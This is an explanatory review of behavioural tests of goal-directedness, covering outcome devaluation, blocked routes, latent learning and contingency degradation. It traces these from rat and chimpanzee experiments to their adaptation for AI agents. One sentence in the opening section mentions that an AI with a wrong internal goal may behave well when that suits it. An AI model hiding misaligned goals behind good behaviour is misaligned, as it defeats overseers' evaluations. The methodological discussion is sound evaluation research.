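# Behavioural tests of goal-directedness: changing a goal's value and blocking the route, from animals to artificial agents

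## What the tests ask and how they work

Behavioural tests of goal-directedness are experiments to find out whether a trained agent acts because of what its action will bring about, or repeats the action because it was rewarded in the past. The agent can be a rat, a person or a computer program, and it already performs the rewarded action reliably. Psychologists have run such experiments on animals for about a century, and machine-learning researchers now run versions of them on artificial agents.

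Success at the trained task doesn't show whether an agent is goal-directed. Suppose an agent starts each run in front of two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor of eight squares that leads to a red room worth five points. The right door opens onto another corridor of eight squares that leads to a blue room worth three points. A side passage connects the right-hand corridor to the red room, which is twelve squares away by that route. After some training, the agent goes left every time.

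Two different agents would do this. The first has learned what lies behind each door and what it is worth, and on every run it works out that left is better. The second has learned only to go left at the doors and then straight on. In these experiments, an outcome is the event an action produces, such as getting food, reaching a square or receiving a reward. A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps select the actions that lead to it. The first agent has a goal representation of the red room, and its behaviour is goal-directed because it depends on both what the agent expects the action to bring about and what that outcome is currently worth. The second agent has a habit, which is a response that a situation triggers because the response earned reward there before, regardless of what its outcome is worth now.

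Watching more runs would not help distinguish the two hypotheses, because both agents go left with the same probability. Failures are also hard to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, and that a system with the wrong internal goal may still behave well when doing so is useful to it. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that evaluators of AI agents should disturb an agent's circumstances and interpret how its actions change, as behavioural scientists do, instead of relying mostly on performance scores.

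### Two things to change

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, has a standard notation for the parts of the maze, which *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) sets out. A state *s* is a situation the agent can be in, here the square it occupies. An action *a* is something it can do there, such as stepping left. The transition function T(s′|s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. In this maze, a step leads to the next square unless a wall is in the way. The reward function R(s) gives the expected reward in each state, which is five in the red room, three in the blue room and zero elsewhere. The policy π(a|s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written as the probability of each action in each state.

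The policy is the only one of these that is sure to be inside the agent. The maze has a transition function and a reward function even if the agent has no copy of either.

An experimenter can therefore change two things. A revaluation test changes the value of an outcome after training and checks whether the actions leading to it change at once. If the experimenter empties the red room, the best first move becomes a step to the right, towards the blue room. Lowering an outcome's value, as here, is called devaluation. A route-blocking test keeps the rewards the same but closes a trained path, and checks whether the agent takes the best remaining path without relearning. If the experimenter walls up the left corridor, the best first move is again to the right, but this time to reach the red room through the side passage.

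The broader terms are reward revaluation, a change in what a state is worth, and transition revaluation, a change in which state follows which. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that matched the two closely. People learned two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences only from the second stimulus on, with a change. In one condition the two rewards were swapped, and in the other the third stimuli were swapped but kept their original rewards. Either way, the sequence that used to end in the larger reward now ended in the smaller one. Participants then had to choose between the two opening stimuli, which they hadn't seen since the change.

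Both changes are small and local, which makes them hard for some learners. Carvalho and colleagues explain that an agent with a model of its environment, called a model-based learner, can usually make a local correction and keep the rest of what it knows. If the red room is empty, it changes one entry in its model. A model-free learner, which stores only a value for each action, has more to correct, because the value of every step along the left corridor now wrongly includes the five points at the end.

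### The four steps

Most of the experiments share a design:

1. Train the agent until it performs the action reliably.
2. Change one thing, the outcome's worth or the route, where the agent cannot practise the trained action.
3. Return the agent to the start and record what it does before new feedback can teach it the answer.
4. Compare the result with a control, in which a similar change makes no difference to what the agent should do.

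Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, ran a version of this test with 24 people, who played thieves looking for money in a building. From a starting place they went left or right to one of two further places, where a second choice earned them cash. Once they had learned the whole layout, they spent a phase visiting only the two later places. In half of the blocks, the amounts there changed so that the best first move reversed. Participants then returned to the start and chose left or right four times, without seeing where the choice led or what it paid. To choose correctly, they had to combine what they had learned earlier about where each first move led with what they had learned later about how much each place paid.

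The other half of the blocks were controls. Participants went through the same middle phase, but the average amounts stayed the same, so a change of preference at the start would have been a mistake. Without these blocks, someone who had forgotten the first phase or stopped paying attention might switch choices and be mistaken for a planner. Changed rewards might also disrupt choices simply because they are surprising. Momennejad and colleagues therefore made the payments in half of the blocks of each kind vary around a fixed average, so surprises also occurred in blocks that required no replanning.

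Experimenters usually lower a food's value to an animal by feeding it that food before the test. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats that had learned two actions, each for a different food, were given 15 grams of one of the foods for an hour. They then had ten minutes in which both actions were available but neither produced food. In a second test, the rats were given the other food beforehand. After testing, the rats could eat both foods freely, and the experimenters weighed what they ate. This check matters because if a rat still has an appetite for the supposedly devalued food, its continued pressing for that food isn't evidence of habit.

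Route-blocking tests fit the design less neatly, because the agent often learns about the barrier by running into it during the test. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, trained nine rats and 18 people to reach a hidden goal in an open square of 100 removable floor sections. They then removed sections to make 25 different layouts, with ten trials on each. Simulated agents did the same task, starting with the correct values for the open square. The model-free ones tended to stay stuck in the same region when a gap cut across their learned route. Both rats and people reached the goal more often in the last five trials on a layout than in the first five, so the later trials mix replanning with ordinary learning. The early trials are the most informative, because the agent may already know that the old path is closed but should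 not yet have found out by trial which other path works. A suitable control would be a barrier across a corridor that the best route doesn't use.

### Why the outcome has to be missing

An extinction test is a test phase in which the experimenter withholds the outcome, so that the agent cannot learn its new value from the result of acting. Suppose a rat that presses a lever purely out of habit has just eaten its fill of pellets. If the lever still delivers pellets, the rat presses, gets something it doesn't want, and after enough of these pellets presses less. Its habit has weakened through new experience, but its record looks like that of a rat that knew from the start what the lever would bring.

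*Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a session that included both conditions. Pressing produced nothing for the first five minutes, then produced the training food again for 25 minutes. Only the first five minutes can distinguish the two kinds of control. On the control day, the rats ate their fill of a different pellet, which they knew but had never earned by pressing, so that they were equally full when tested on both days.

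Pressing declines in extinction even without devaluation, because it is no longer rewarded. Researchers also need the control to account for this decline. The test result is the difference between the devalued and control conditions, preferably measured early in the session.

### Two scores

The devaluation index turns that difference into a number:

(valued − devalued) / (valued + devalued)

where each term is a count of responses. If a rat presses 30 times for the food it still wants and 10 times for the food it has had enough of, the index is 20/40, or 0.5. Twenty presses for each gives 0, and no presses at all for the devalued food gives 1. Dividing by the total removes differences in vigour, so a rat that presses 60 and 20 times also scores 0.5. So does a rat that presses three times and once, which is a reason to look at the raw counts as well.

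Formulas differ between papers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, use the index above, while the mouse study *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* divides valued responses by total responses. With the second formula, the rat with 30 and 10 presses scores 0.75, and an indifferent animal scores 0.5. A reported index of 0.5 can therefore mean clear sensitivity to the outcome's value under the first formula, or no sensitivity under the second.

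A low index doesn't prove habit either. Huang and colleagues trained rats on two levers for two foods and then swapped the foods. Rats with a history of heavy alcohol drinking had a normal index before the swap, but afterwards their index was lower than that of water-drinking rats. The researchers interpreted this as a failure to learn the new pairings. An animal that doesn't know which lever earns which food can't selectively avoid the lever for the devalued food, however goal-directed it is, so it helps to test that knowledge separately. In the human task in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants had to answer six questions in a row correctly about which action earned which snack from a vending machine before the experimenters devalued anything.

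The natural score for route-blocking tests is route efficiency, the length of the shortest available route divided by the length of the route taken. Suppose the left corridor is closed and the agent wanders a little before finding the side passage, covering 16 squares where 12 would have been enough. Its efficiency is 12/16, or 0.75. The shortest route is measured with the block in place, because an agent that took the best detour would score only 0.67 against the old eight-square route.

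Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length (SPL), the version that became common for artificial agents. Each run scores zero if the agent fails and its route efficiency, capped at one, if it succeeds. SPL is the average over runs. In their examples, an agent that succeeds in half of its runs by perfect routes scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as it needs to. Success and efficiency are therefore worth reporting separately, because SPL can give the same score to an agent that sometimes gets stuck for good at a blocked path and one that always finds a way round.

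SPL is still in use, for instance in the Minecraft benchmark *Mine Odyssey* (2026), but it measures only distance. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) argues that the shortest path is not always the fastest, and that pausing or turning on the spot doesn't lower the agent's score. An experimenter may want to record a long pause in front of a new barrier, which would need a separate measure.

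### Where a change can enter an artificial agent

A rat learns that a food has lost its value by eating it, as rats did in the first devaluation experiments. An artificial agent may have no comparable way to learn that a reward has changed. Many trained networks receive reward only as a signal during training, not as an input when they act. If the experimenter sets the reward in the red room to zero after training and runs such a network again, it will still go left. This result doesn't show whether the agent is goal-directed, because the agent has received no information about the change. The experimenter therefore has to choose whether to convey the change through the agent's weights, its context or memory, or an explicit goal input.

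In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe a machine version of the devaluation experiment in which the agent first earns rewards for responses to cues. In one variant, a separate training phase then sets the reward for one outcome to zero, with no signal to the agent, and the agent is tested without feedback. This variant is the closest to the animal procedure. An agent that passes has connected something learned in the separate phase with a choice that the phase never included. But extra training further adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, which can also shift that choice by accident or damage the network in general. Researchers should therefore compare the agent with an identical copy, which animal researchers cannot do, after training the copy for the same number of steps on neutral material.

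Failure is harder to interpret when the model learned the new fact through training. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that networks use information stored in their weights much less flexibly than the same information in their input. A language model trained on "X is Y's son" may be unable to produce the reverse, "Y is X's parent", though it does so easily when the original sentence is in its prompt. Similarly, a model trained on the fact that the red room is empty might keep choosing the left door, even though it would have chosen the right door if the prompt had stated that fact. The failure would then come from how training stored the fact, and wouldn't show that the model's choices ignore outcomes.

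The context is whatever the agent can read as it acts, such as instructions, a record of earlier moves, or a memory file it reads at the start. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) distinguishes a network that computes a temporary memory from new data and leaves its weights unchanged from one that has the data written into its weights and can then answer with nothing in context. Schulz and Scheuber's other variant uses the context by telling the agent that an outcome is now worthless, as the vending-machine experiment did with people. This makes failing the test stronger evidence against goal-directedness, because the agent had the information in context, but it makes passing weaker evidence for it, at least for a language model, whose training text is full of people who stop doing things that are no longer worthwhile. To find out whether the agent's own history matters, Schulz and Scheuber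 propose testing a "told copy", which is the same model without the training but with a description of the training history. If the copy behaves the same way as the trained agent, the training has added nothing that a description couldn't supply.

An experimenter can check whether a change is in an agent's weights or only in its context by starting a new conversation with nothing carried over, including memory files. If the change survives, it is in the weights. In an extinction test, freezing the weights does not stop the agent from learning within its context, so the experimenter must also hide the outcomes.

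An explicit goal input is the part of an agent's input that names the target. Anderson and colleagues list the usual forms as coordinates, a category label such as "refrigerator", an image or a sentence. The policy then depends on both the state and the goal, so an experimenter can redirect the agent by changing the input from "red room" to "blue room". If the agent changes course to match, its behaviour depends on the input, but the test may show nothing more. An agent that has practised both targets could have stored one response for "red" and another for "blue", without knowing what either room contains or how the corridors connect. The result is more informative when training never combined that goal with that starting place, because the agent then has no practised response to use.

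## Blocked paths and unrewarded exploration in animals, from 1917

By the 1920s psychologists disagreed about what a hungry rat learns when it learns a maze. Stimulus-response theorists, of whom Clark Hull became the best known, thought that reward strengthens a link between what the rat senses at a junction and the turn it makes there. They saw a practised run as a chain of responses, in which each turn brings the rat to the sights and smells that trigger the next. Edward Tolman, at the University of California, thought that the rat learns where the food is and how the parts of the maze fit together, and uses this knowledge to choose its turns.

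*Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the dispute, describes how Tolman's group later divided the possibilities more finely. Training might dispose a rat to follow paths with certain features, such as a pattern of knotholes in the wood, to turn right at the choice point, or to head for the place where the food is, perhaps under the window. The group ruled out the first possibility because earlier experiments suggested that rats have trouble using cues inside the maze. The other two look the same on ordinary runs.

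### Detours around a fence

In a book published in German in 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described what chimpanzees, dogs and chickens did when a wire fence stood between them and food. He assumed that an animal with good eyesight will go straight for food it can see, without having to learn to. A detour begins with a move away from the food, so he took it as better evidence that the animal had worked out the route beforehand. Chimpanzees and dogs usually got round the fence, while chickens often kept trying to go through it.

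Reaching the food doesn't show that an animal solved the detour, because it can get there by accident. It may bump into the fence, give up, wander off, and catch sight of the food again from the end of the fence. Köhler therefore counted a detour as a real solution if the animal went from the start to the food in one continuous line, but not if it zigzagged along the fence and moved smoothly only once it had a clear view. Later experimenters added exits that led nowhere, to make accidental success less likely, or scored only the first trial.

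Failure on a detour test is also ambiguous. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* describes one of Köhler's dogs, which kept pushing against a small fence when the food lay directly behind it. Köhler blamed "the very nearness" of the food. Dogs found the detour easier when the food was further away, which would be odd if their difficulty were working out the route. The likelier explanation is poor inhibition, meaning that the animal can't hold back a direct approach even when it knows a better route.

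*The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reviewed the experiments that followed, at least 127 studies on at least 96 species. Cats, dogs, chickens, mice and human infants all tend to do better with an opaque barrier than with a transparent one of the same shape. Because the route is no harder, the difference suggests that seeing the goal interferes with taking the detour. Inexperience could also explain it, since an animal unfamiliar with transparent barriers may not know that it can't walk through them.

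*Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* describes a common control, which is to train the animal on an opaque barrier first. If the animal then fails with a transparent one, it is unlikely to be because it doesn't know the route. This helps measure inhibition, but it spoils the task as a test of planning because the animal has already practised the detour. More than a century ago, Thorndike saw that chickens tended to ignore a new shortcut after using a detour 75 to 80 times. To test whether animals can plan a detour, researchers need animals that have never made it. In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, the researchers left out the training phase and counted the trials each bird needed to make six correct detours in a row, but that score mixes inhibition with learning.

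Much of the recent work tests inhibition. Researchers gave 36 species food in a transparent cylinder open only at the ends. Great apes did best, and scores rose with absolute brain size. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws later scored about as well as the apes despite having far smaller brains, while parrots did poorly. These results are little help in determining whether an animal represents a goal it can't see.

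To test whether an animal keeps a goal's position in mind, the goal has to disappear while the animal is on its way. Octopuses that saw food behind a barrier and then had to go through an opaque corridor chose the correct one of two exits about three times in four. Chicks have solved a version in which they turn away from the goal and choose among four compartments, two of which lead to it. In a copy of the chicks' apparatus, 22 of 24 robots also chose a correct compartment, though they had no map or other internal record of where the goal was. They relied on exploratory movement, sensory feedback and the shape of the enclosure. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that this shows the task can be solved without a goal representation, but not how chicks solve it.

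### Learning without reward

If reward builds a chain of responses, a rat that wanders through a maze without finding food should learn little of use there. Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 with a six-unit maze, which hungry rats ran once a day. One group found food at the end every day. Another was fed later in their home cages and first found food in the maze on day seven. A third group first found it on day three. Errors in these last two groups hardly fell until the rats first ate in the maze, then dropped steeply. Blodgett called what the rats had learned before that meal "latent learning", a term Lampinen and colleagues later borrowed for their argument about neural networks.

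Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units. They also added a group that never found food, to show how far errors would fall through practice alone. Their main group first found food on day 11. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows these rats doing as well on day 12 as rats that had found food every day.

The timing is hard to explain with a theory in which reward strengthens turns. Only one meal came between the poor run on day 11 and the good run on day 12, and it came at the end of a run that still included many wrong turns. A reward that strengthened whatever the rat had just done would have strengthened those as well. The rats seem to have already known a good deal about the maze, and to have used that knowledge once food raised the value of reaching the end box.

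Stimulus-response theorists replied that the unfed rats did get some reward, because reaching the end of the maze got them out of it and they later got a meal in the home cage. These rewards might have built up weak habits, which the food on day 11 then energised. Hull's later theory moved partly towards this view by treating incentive separately from habit strength. On this view, behaviour is still a chain of responses, but performance no longer simply shows how much an animal has learned.

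### Three paths to one food box

Latent-learning experiments change the reward at the end of the maze but not the route to it. In another 1930 experiment, reported in *"Insight" in rats*, Tolman and Honzik left the food in place and blocked the route.

Three paths began at the same junction. Path 1 was the shortest. Path 2 was longer and joined path 1 partway along, so the two shared the last stretch before the food. Path 3 was the longest and bypassed that stretch. A barrier on path 1 before the shared stretch blocked only path 1, while a barrier on the shared stretch blocked both paths 1 and 2.

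Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, emulated the procedure with simulated rats and laid it out step by step:

1. On the first day the rat made one forced run along each path, followed by nine runs on which it could choose. It came to prefer path 1.
2. On each of the next 13 days, ten runs had a barrier on path 1 alone. The entrances to paths 2 and 3 stayed shut until the rat had gone up to the barrier and come back, and then it chose between them. Two further runs each day had no barrier, to keep up the preference for path 1.
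3. On day 15 the barrier moved to the shared stretch for seven runs. Again the rat ran into it, came back to the junction and chose between paths 2 and 3.

By day 15 the rat had met the old barrier on 130 runs, and path 2 had been the better choice every time. If it had learned "after a barrier, take path 2", it should do so again. But path 2 now led to the far side of the junction and into the new barrier, so a rat that knew how the paths connected should take path 3 without trying path 2 first. The real rats tended to choose path 3, and so did Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats.

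The two open paths at the junction matter. If Tolman and Honzik had built only paths 1 and 3 and closed path 1, every rat that kept moving would have ended up on path 3, whether it planned, chose at random or tried its next habit after the first had failed. With path 2 also open, a rat could make the mistake of taking it, as its training favoured.

The comparison between the two barrier positions also helps against another explanation, that the rat just keeps away from wherever it has met a barrier. Suppose the two barriers stand close together, one just before the junction of paths 1 and 2 and one just after it. The explanations then predict different pairs of choices:

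| What guides the rat | Barrier on path 1 alone | Barrier on the shared stretch |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of the paths by how well they have paid | Path 2 | Path 2 |
| Avoidance of the whole area around a barrier | Path 3 | Path 3 |
| Knowledge of how the paths connect | Path 2 | Path 3 |

Neither column is enough alone. The avoidance explanation also assumes much of what Tolman wanted to show, because a rat that avoids path 2 for leading to the blocked area has to know where path 2 leads. The explanation can do without that knowledge only if the rat sees the barrier from the first junction and shies away from it, which walls or a less conspicuous barrier would prevent.

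A barrier in an unfamiliar spot might also unsettle the rat enough to break its habit of taking path 2. A control would put the barrier in a new spot on the early part of path 1, where path 2 is still the correct choice. Only the first of the seven runs on day 15 is a clean test, because a rat that tries path 2 on that run finds it closed and may avoid it on later runs for that reason.

The simulation suggests one way a rat might do this. A signal spreads backwards from the food through a network of connected places, weakening with each step. A barrier stops it, so the strongest signal at the junction arrives by the shortest open path. When Martinet and colleagues made the maze four times as large, simulated rats without a second, coarser map of the corridors no longer showed a reliable preference between paths 2 and 3, because the signal faded over the longer distance. An animal could fail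 in a large maze for the same reason, even if it remembered the layout accurately.

### The sunburst maze

The rats in the three-path maze had run every path before, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would choose a path they had never used. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) took up that question in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, partly to repair Tolman's theory. Tolman had said that rats "expect" food at a place. If that meant only that a hungry rat runs down the path it was trained on, Tolman and his co-authors admitted, the theory differed from its rivals in little more than vocabulary. They proposed a new definition that an experiment could test. A rat expects food at a location if, when its trained path is blocked and other paths are available, it takes the one that points straight to that location.

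The experimenters used 56 female rats from two lines, one bred for good maze performance and the other for poor. Each rat crossed a round table about 90 centimetres wide, entered a short alley, turned left, then right, then right again, and ran down a long straight path to the food. The only light in the room was a 5-watt desk lamp just behind the food, pointing down that last stretch. After five full runs, they removed the food box and most of the old path, blocked the alley, and set 12 long paths around the table at intervals of ten degrees. Path 6 ended about ten centimetres from where the entrance to the food box had been.

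Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 ran to the end of path 6, when between four and five would be expected by chance. Path 1, the furthest to the right, was the next most common choice, with nine rats. Only 9% chose either of the two paths closest to the trained one.

The experimenters also set out six shorter paths on the left, where the room was too small for long ones, and excluded them from the count. Eight rats chose a short path first and were then allowed to choose again, which favours the side where the food had been. But this can't explain the whole result. Four of the eight then chose path 1, so even if the other four all chose path 6, 15 rats still chose path 6 first.

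The rats may just have run to the lamp. Tolman and colleagues argued against this because a rat on path 6 saw the lamp at an angle of 50 degrees, not head-on as in training. If that view was similar enough to attract the rat, the views from paths 5 and 7, at 40 and 60 degrees, should have been attractive too, but only five rats took either path. They thought the rats used the lamp as a landmark to judge where they were. However, they never moved the lamp away from the food, which would have directly tested whether the rats were running to the lamp.

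Tolman made the result famous in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), which distinguishes a strip-like map, holding little more than one route to the goal, from a broad one that also places the route in its surroundings. Either map gets the rat to the food when nothing has changed, but only the broad one helps much when the path is closed or the start has moved. Tolman took the choice of path 6 as a sign that the rats had a broad map. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that the article is badly distorted by the common reading of it as the point where Tolman abandoned behaviourism for a psychology of inner representations. The 1946 definition gives this argument some support, since it explains "expects food" entirely by what a rat would do under stated conditions.

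### Attempts to repeat the shortcut

Tolman's shortcut result has rarely been replicated. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 13 published studies with 47 experiments, including the original, and found that animals or people favoured the shortcut above chance in only 17 percent of the experiments. In 32 percent they favoured a path next to the trained one, and in 26 percent they had no preference. In most of the rest they favoured unremarkable paths, and in a few they favoured the outermost path or headed for a cue such as the light. The counting method favoured the shortcut, because a tie between it and another type of path counted as a shortcut.

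The lamp was not the main problem, at least for rats. Several groups moved it between training and test, and their rats didn't follow it. In one circular version of the maze, a single path led directly to both the lamp and the food's old location, but most rats took paths next to the trained one, which headed the opposite way. People behaved differently in *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*, where participants in a virtual copy of the maze either followed the trained route or used the light as a beacon. Wilson and Wilson (2018) used another virtual version in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* and found that people trained without a distinctive cue near the goal didn't choose the shortcut.

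Other cues could have helped the original rats. The experimenters turned the table between rats but left the paths in place, so scent trails could have remained. A year later Benbow Ritchie, one of the three authors, found that rats in another maze were navigating by their home cages, which stood in the same room. Nobody knows where the cages were in 1946. Later groups that washed the maze or rotated its paths found no convincing evidence that rats took shortcuts, but their results don't establish which cues Tolman's rats used.

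Earlier maze training doesn't satisfactorily explain the difference in results either. Before the experiment, the original rats had spent 18 days in a maze with 17 choice points, which may have made them calmer and readier to explore than the untrained rats in many later studies. But two groups closely copied the original apparatus and training schedule, using some rats with prior maze training, and still found no preference for the shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves also consider the rats' breeding, age, sex and eyesight, and none accounts for the difference.

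The rats instead favoured the paths next to the blocked one. If they were trying to rejoin their old route beyond the barrier, they should have preferred whichever neighbouring path was more likely to cross that route, but across the experiments they showed no such preference. They may have been repeating the trained movement as nearly as they could. However, some untrained rats also favoured the neighbouring paths until the experimenters removed the training path. Part of the preference therefore comes from the apparatus, and experimenters need to test untrained animals to find out how much.

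An animal that does take a shortcut need not be using a map. It can keep track of its own turns and distances and add them up into a direct line to the goal. Four blind rats in one study favoured the shortcut, which fits this idea. But errors build up in such a sum, so choices should spread to the paths on either side of the shortcut. Tolman's rats took those paths, 5 and 7, less often than chance, and nobody has explained this well.

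These failures are weaker evidence against spatial knowledge than they may seem. The sunburst test closes one path and also gives the rat a dozen new ones, in a layout it has often never seen before. Novelty can make rats explore or freeze, and in one replication 53 percent made no final choice at all. Rats may also fail the test without being lost. In another study, four rats took the shortcut in only one of 16 tests, although the directional signal from brain cells that track which way the head is facing shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test. Wilson and Wilson also asked their participants to point to the goal from the place where they chose a path. The group that took the shortcut most often pointed no more accurately than the groups that didn't take it.

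## Devaluing the outcome: the lever-press experiments and the dispute over habits, from 1980

Psychologists who took up Tolman's question around 1980 changed the food's value instead of blocking a path to it. They put a rat in a small chamber where pressing a lever could deliver food. The chamber had no unfamiliar paths to frighten the rat and no distant lamp to attract it. Once the experimenter made the food disgusting, the rat should press less if it had been pressing because it expected that food, but carry on if it had been pressing out of habit.

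In a study reported in 1980, C. D. Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then devalued the pellets by making the rats ill after they ate them. In an extinction test, these rats still pressed about as often as rats that had no reason to avoid sucrose. The result fitted stimulus-response theory, which held that the pellets had strengthened the link between the lever and the press during training, and that nothing that happened to the pellets afterwards could weaken that link.

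### One food earned, the other free

A year later Adams and Anthony Dickinson got the opposite result with a more careful design. Hungry rats received one kind of food only when they pressed the lever, and another kind from time to time whatever they did. Once the rats pressed reliably, Adams and Dickinson conditioned an aversion to one of the foods by letting the rats eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. One group learned to dislike the food it had earned, and the other the food it had got for free. The rats were then given the lever again, but no food. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group.

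The free food is the vital control. It let Adams and Dickinson compare two groups of rats that had all been ill and all disliked a food they had eaten in the chamber. The groups differed only in whether pressing the lever had produced that food, so the rats must have learned something about which food pressing produced. If the experiment had used one food and compared sick rats with healthy ones, the sick rats might have pressed less because illness had weakened them or spoiled their appetite. They might also have done less of everything in the chamber because a food they now disliked used to appear there. In the actual experiment, these explanations apply equally to both groups.

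The rat might simply have been avoiding the lever. The earned food always arrived while the rat was there, so the lever could have become a signal for food the rat now found disgusting. Experimenters can rule out this explanation with a single pole that yields one food when the rat pushes it left and another when the rat pushes it right. The pole is the same whichever food the rat dislikes, so avoiding it would not explain why the rat pushes less in one direction than the other.

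### Training, schedules and choice

Experiments Adams published in 1982 suggest one reason why the first two results disagreed. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as often as the controls. Many psychologists concluded that two processes control pressing. At first the rat presses because it expects the food, and with repetition the chamber and the lever come to trigger the press directly. But the effect of training isn't fully reliable, even in animals. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) cites both successful attempts to reproduce it and a failed one.

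The reward schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of delivering a food pellet, say 1 in 25. A rat that presses 30 times a minute earns 1.2 pellets a minute on average, and one that presses 60 times earns 2.4. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a varying time, say 15 seconds on average, and the next press collects it. If presses come at random moments, doubling the rate from 30 to 60 presses a minute raises the rat's earnings only from about 3.5 pellets a minute to about 3.75.

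In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats trained on a ratio schedule but not in rats trained on an interval schedule. Dickinson proposed that animals learn what an action achieves by noticing that they get more when they do more, which is hard to notice on an interval schedule because extra presses earn little extra reward. The same idea could explain the effect of long training, because a well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and seldom finds out what happens when it presses less.

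Reed, in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, tested this idea on people with an investment game. Each key press spent one unit of a fictitious country's currency and occasionally earned back 40. Reed then announced that one of two currencies had collapsed to a thousandth of its value, and let people continue without showing them any returns. On ratio schedules, people invested less in the collapsed currency. On interval schedules, the collapse had a limited effect, except when the intervals were short. In two later experiments, people reacted to the collapse only if returns had depended strongly on how fast they pressed, and only if they had varied their speed enough to discover this.

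Reed also separated the presses that began a burst from the presses within it, counting a pause of more than a second as the end of a burst. Devaluation mostly reduced the presses within bursts. Reed takes this to mean that a habit starts the burst and goal-directed control keeps it going. If so, the total number of presses in a session includes both habitual and goal-directed presses, and a moderate fall in the total needn't mean that every press became a little less goal-directed.

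Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats on two actions that earned different foods, then devalued one of the foods. When given a choice between the actions, the rats cut back on the one that had earned the devalued food. Long training does not seem to change this. Watson, O’Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, report that habits fail to emerge in animals that have learned more than one action, each with its own outcome. One proposal is that choice keeps the relation between action and outcome noticeable, since each food stops coming while the rat works for the other.

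Training a rat on two actions gives the clearest evidence that it knows what each one produces, because illness, fullness or boredom should affect both actions alike. But training two actions also seems to prevent the habits that many of the experimenters want to study.

### Making the action pointless

Contingency degradation leaves the value of the outcome alone and changes whether the action makes any difference. Hammond (1980) trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water on a schedule that divided the session into one-second cycles. Hammond could then set two probabilities separately: the chance of water after a second with a press, and the chance of water after a second without one. The standard measure of contingency, which Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also use, is the difference between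 them:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

While water came only after presses, ΔP was positive and the rats pressed steadily. Hammond then made water as likely without a press as with one. Water still followed a press as often as before, but ΔP was now zero, and the rats pressed less.

If reward only strengthened the response before it, pressing should not have fallen, because presses still led to reward as often as before. But the free water could have reduced pressing in other ways. It made the rats less thirsty, took up time while they drank, and rewarded whatever else they were doing. A good control therefore gives the rats a different free drink, which also satisfies thirst and takes up time, but they can still get the original drink only by pressing. If pressing falls more when the free drink is the same as the earned one, the rats have learned something about the specific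 outcome of pressing.

Contingency degradation also differs from devaluation in that outcomes keep arriving during the test. A rat that stops pressing after several sessions may have slowly learned from the new pattern of rewards, which it could do even if its pressing were habitual. An early drop in pressing or a later extinction test is more informative.

An animal can also pass one test and fail the other. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to hippocampal structures made rats insensitive to contingency degradation, though they remained sensitive to devaluation.

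### Incentive learning

A devaluation test is only fair if the rat knows that the outcome has lost its value. In the early 1990s, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson showed that rats often don't know this, even when the change seems obvious to an observer. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, describe the first of these experiments, which Balleine published in 1992. Rats learned to press for an unfamiliar food while they were full, and Balleine then tested them hungry in extinction. They pressed more only if they had eaten that food while hungry before the test. Similarly, rats that had trained hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had previously eaten the food while full.

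Dickinson and Balleine used the term incentive learning for the process by which an animal learns an outcome's value by consuming it in a particular state, such as hunger. The animal's actions follow this learned value, so when its state changes, it keeps working for the food according to the old value until it has tried the food in the new state.

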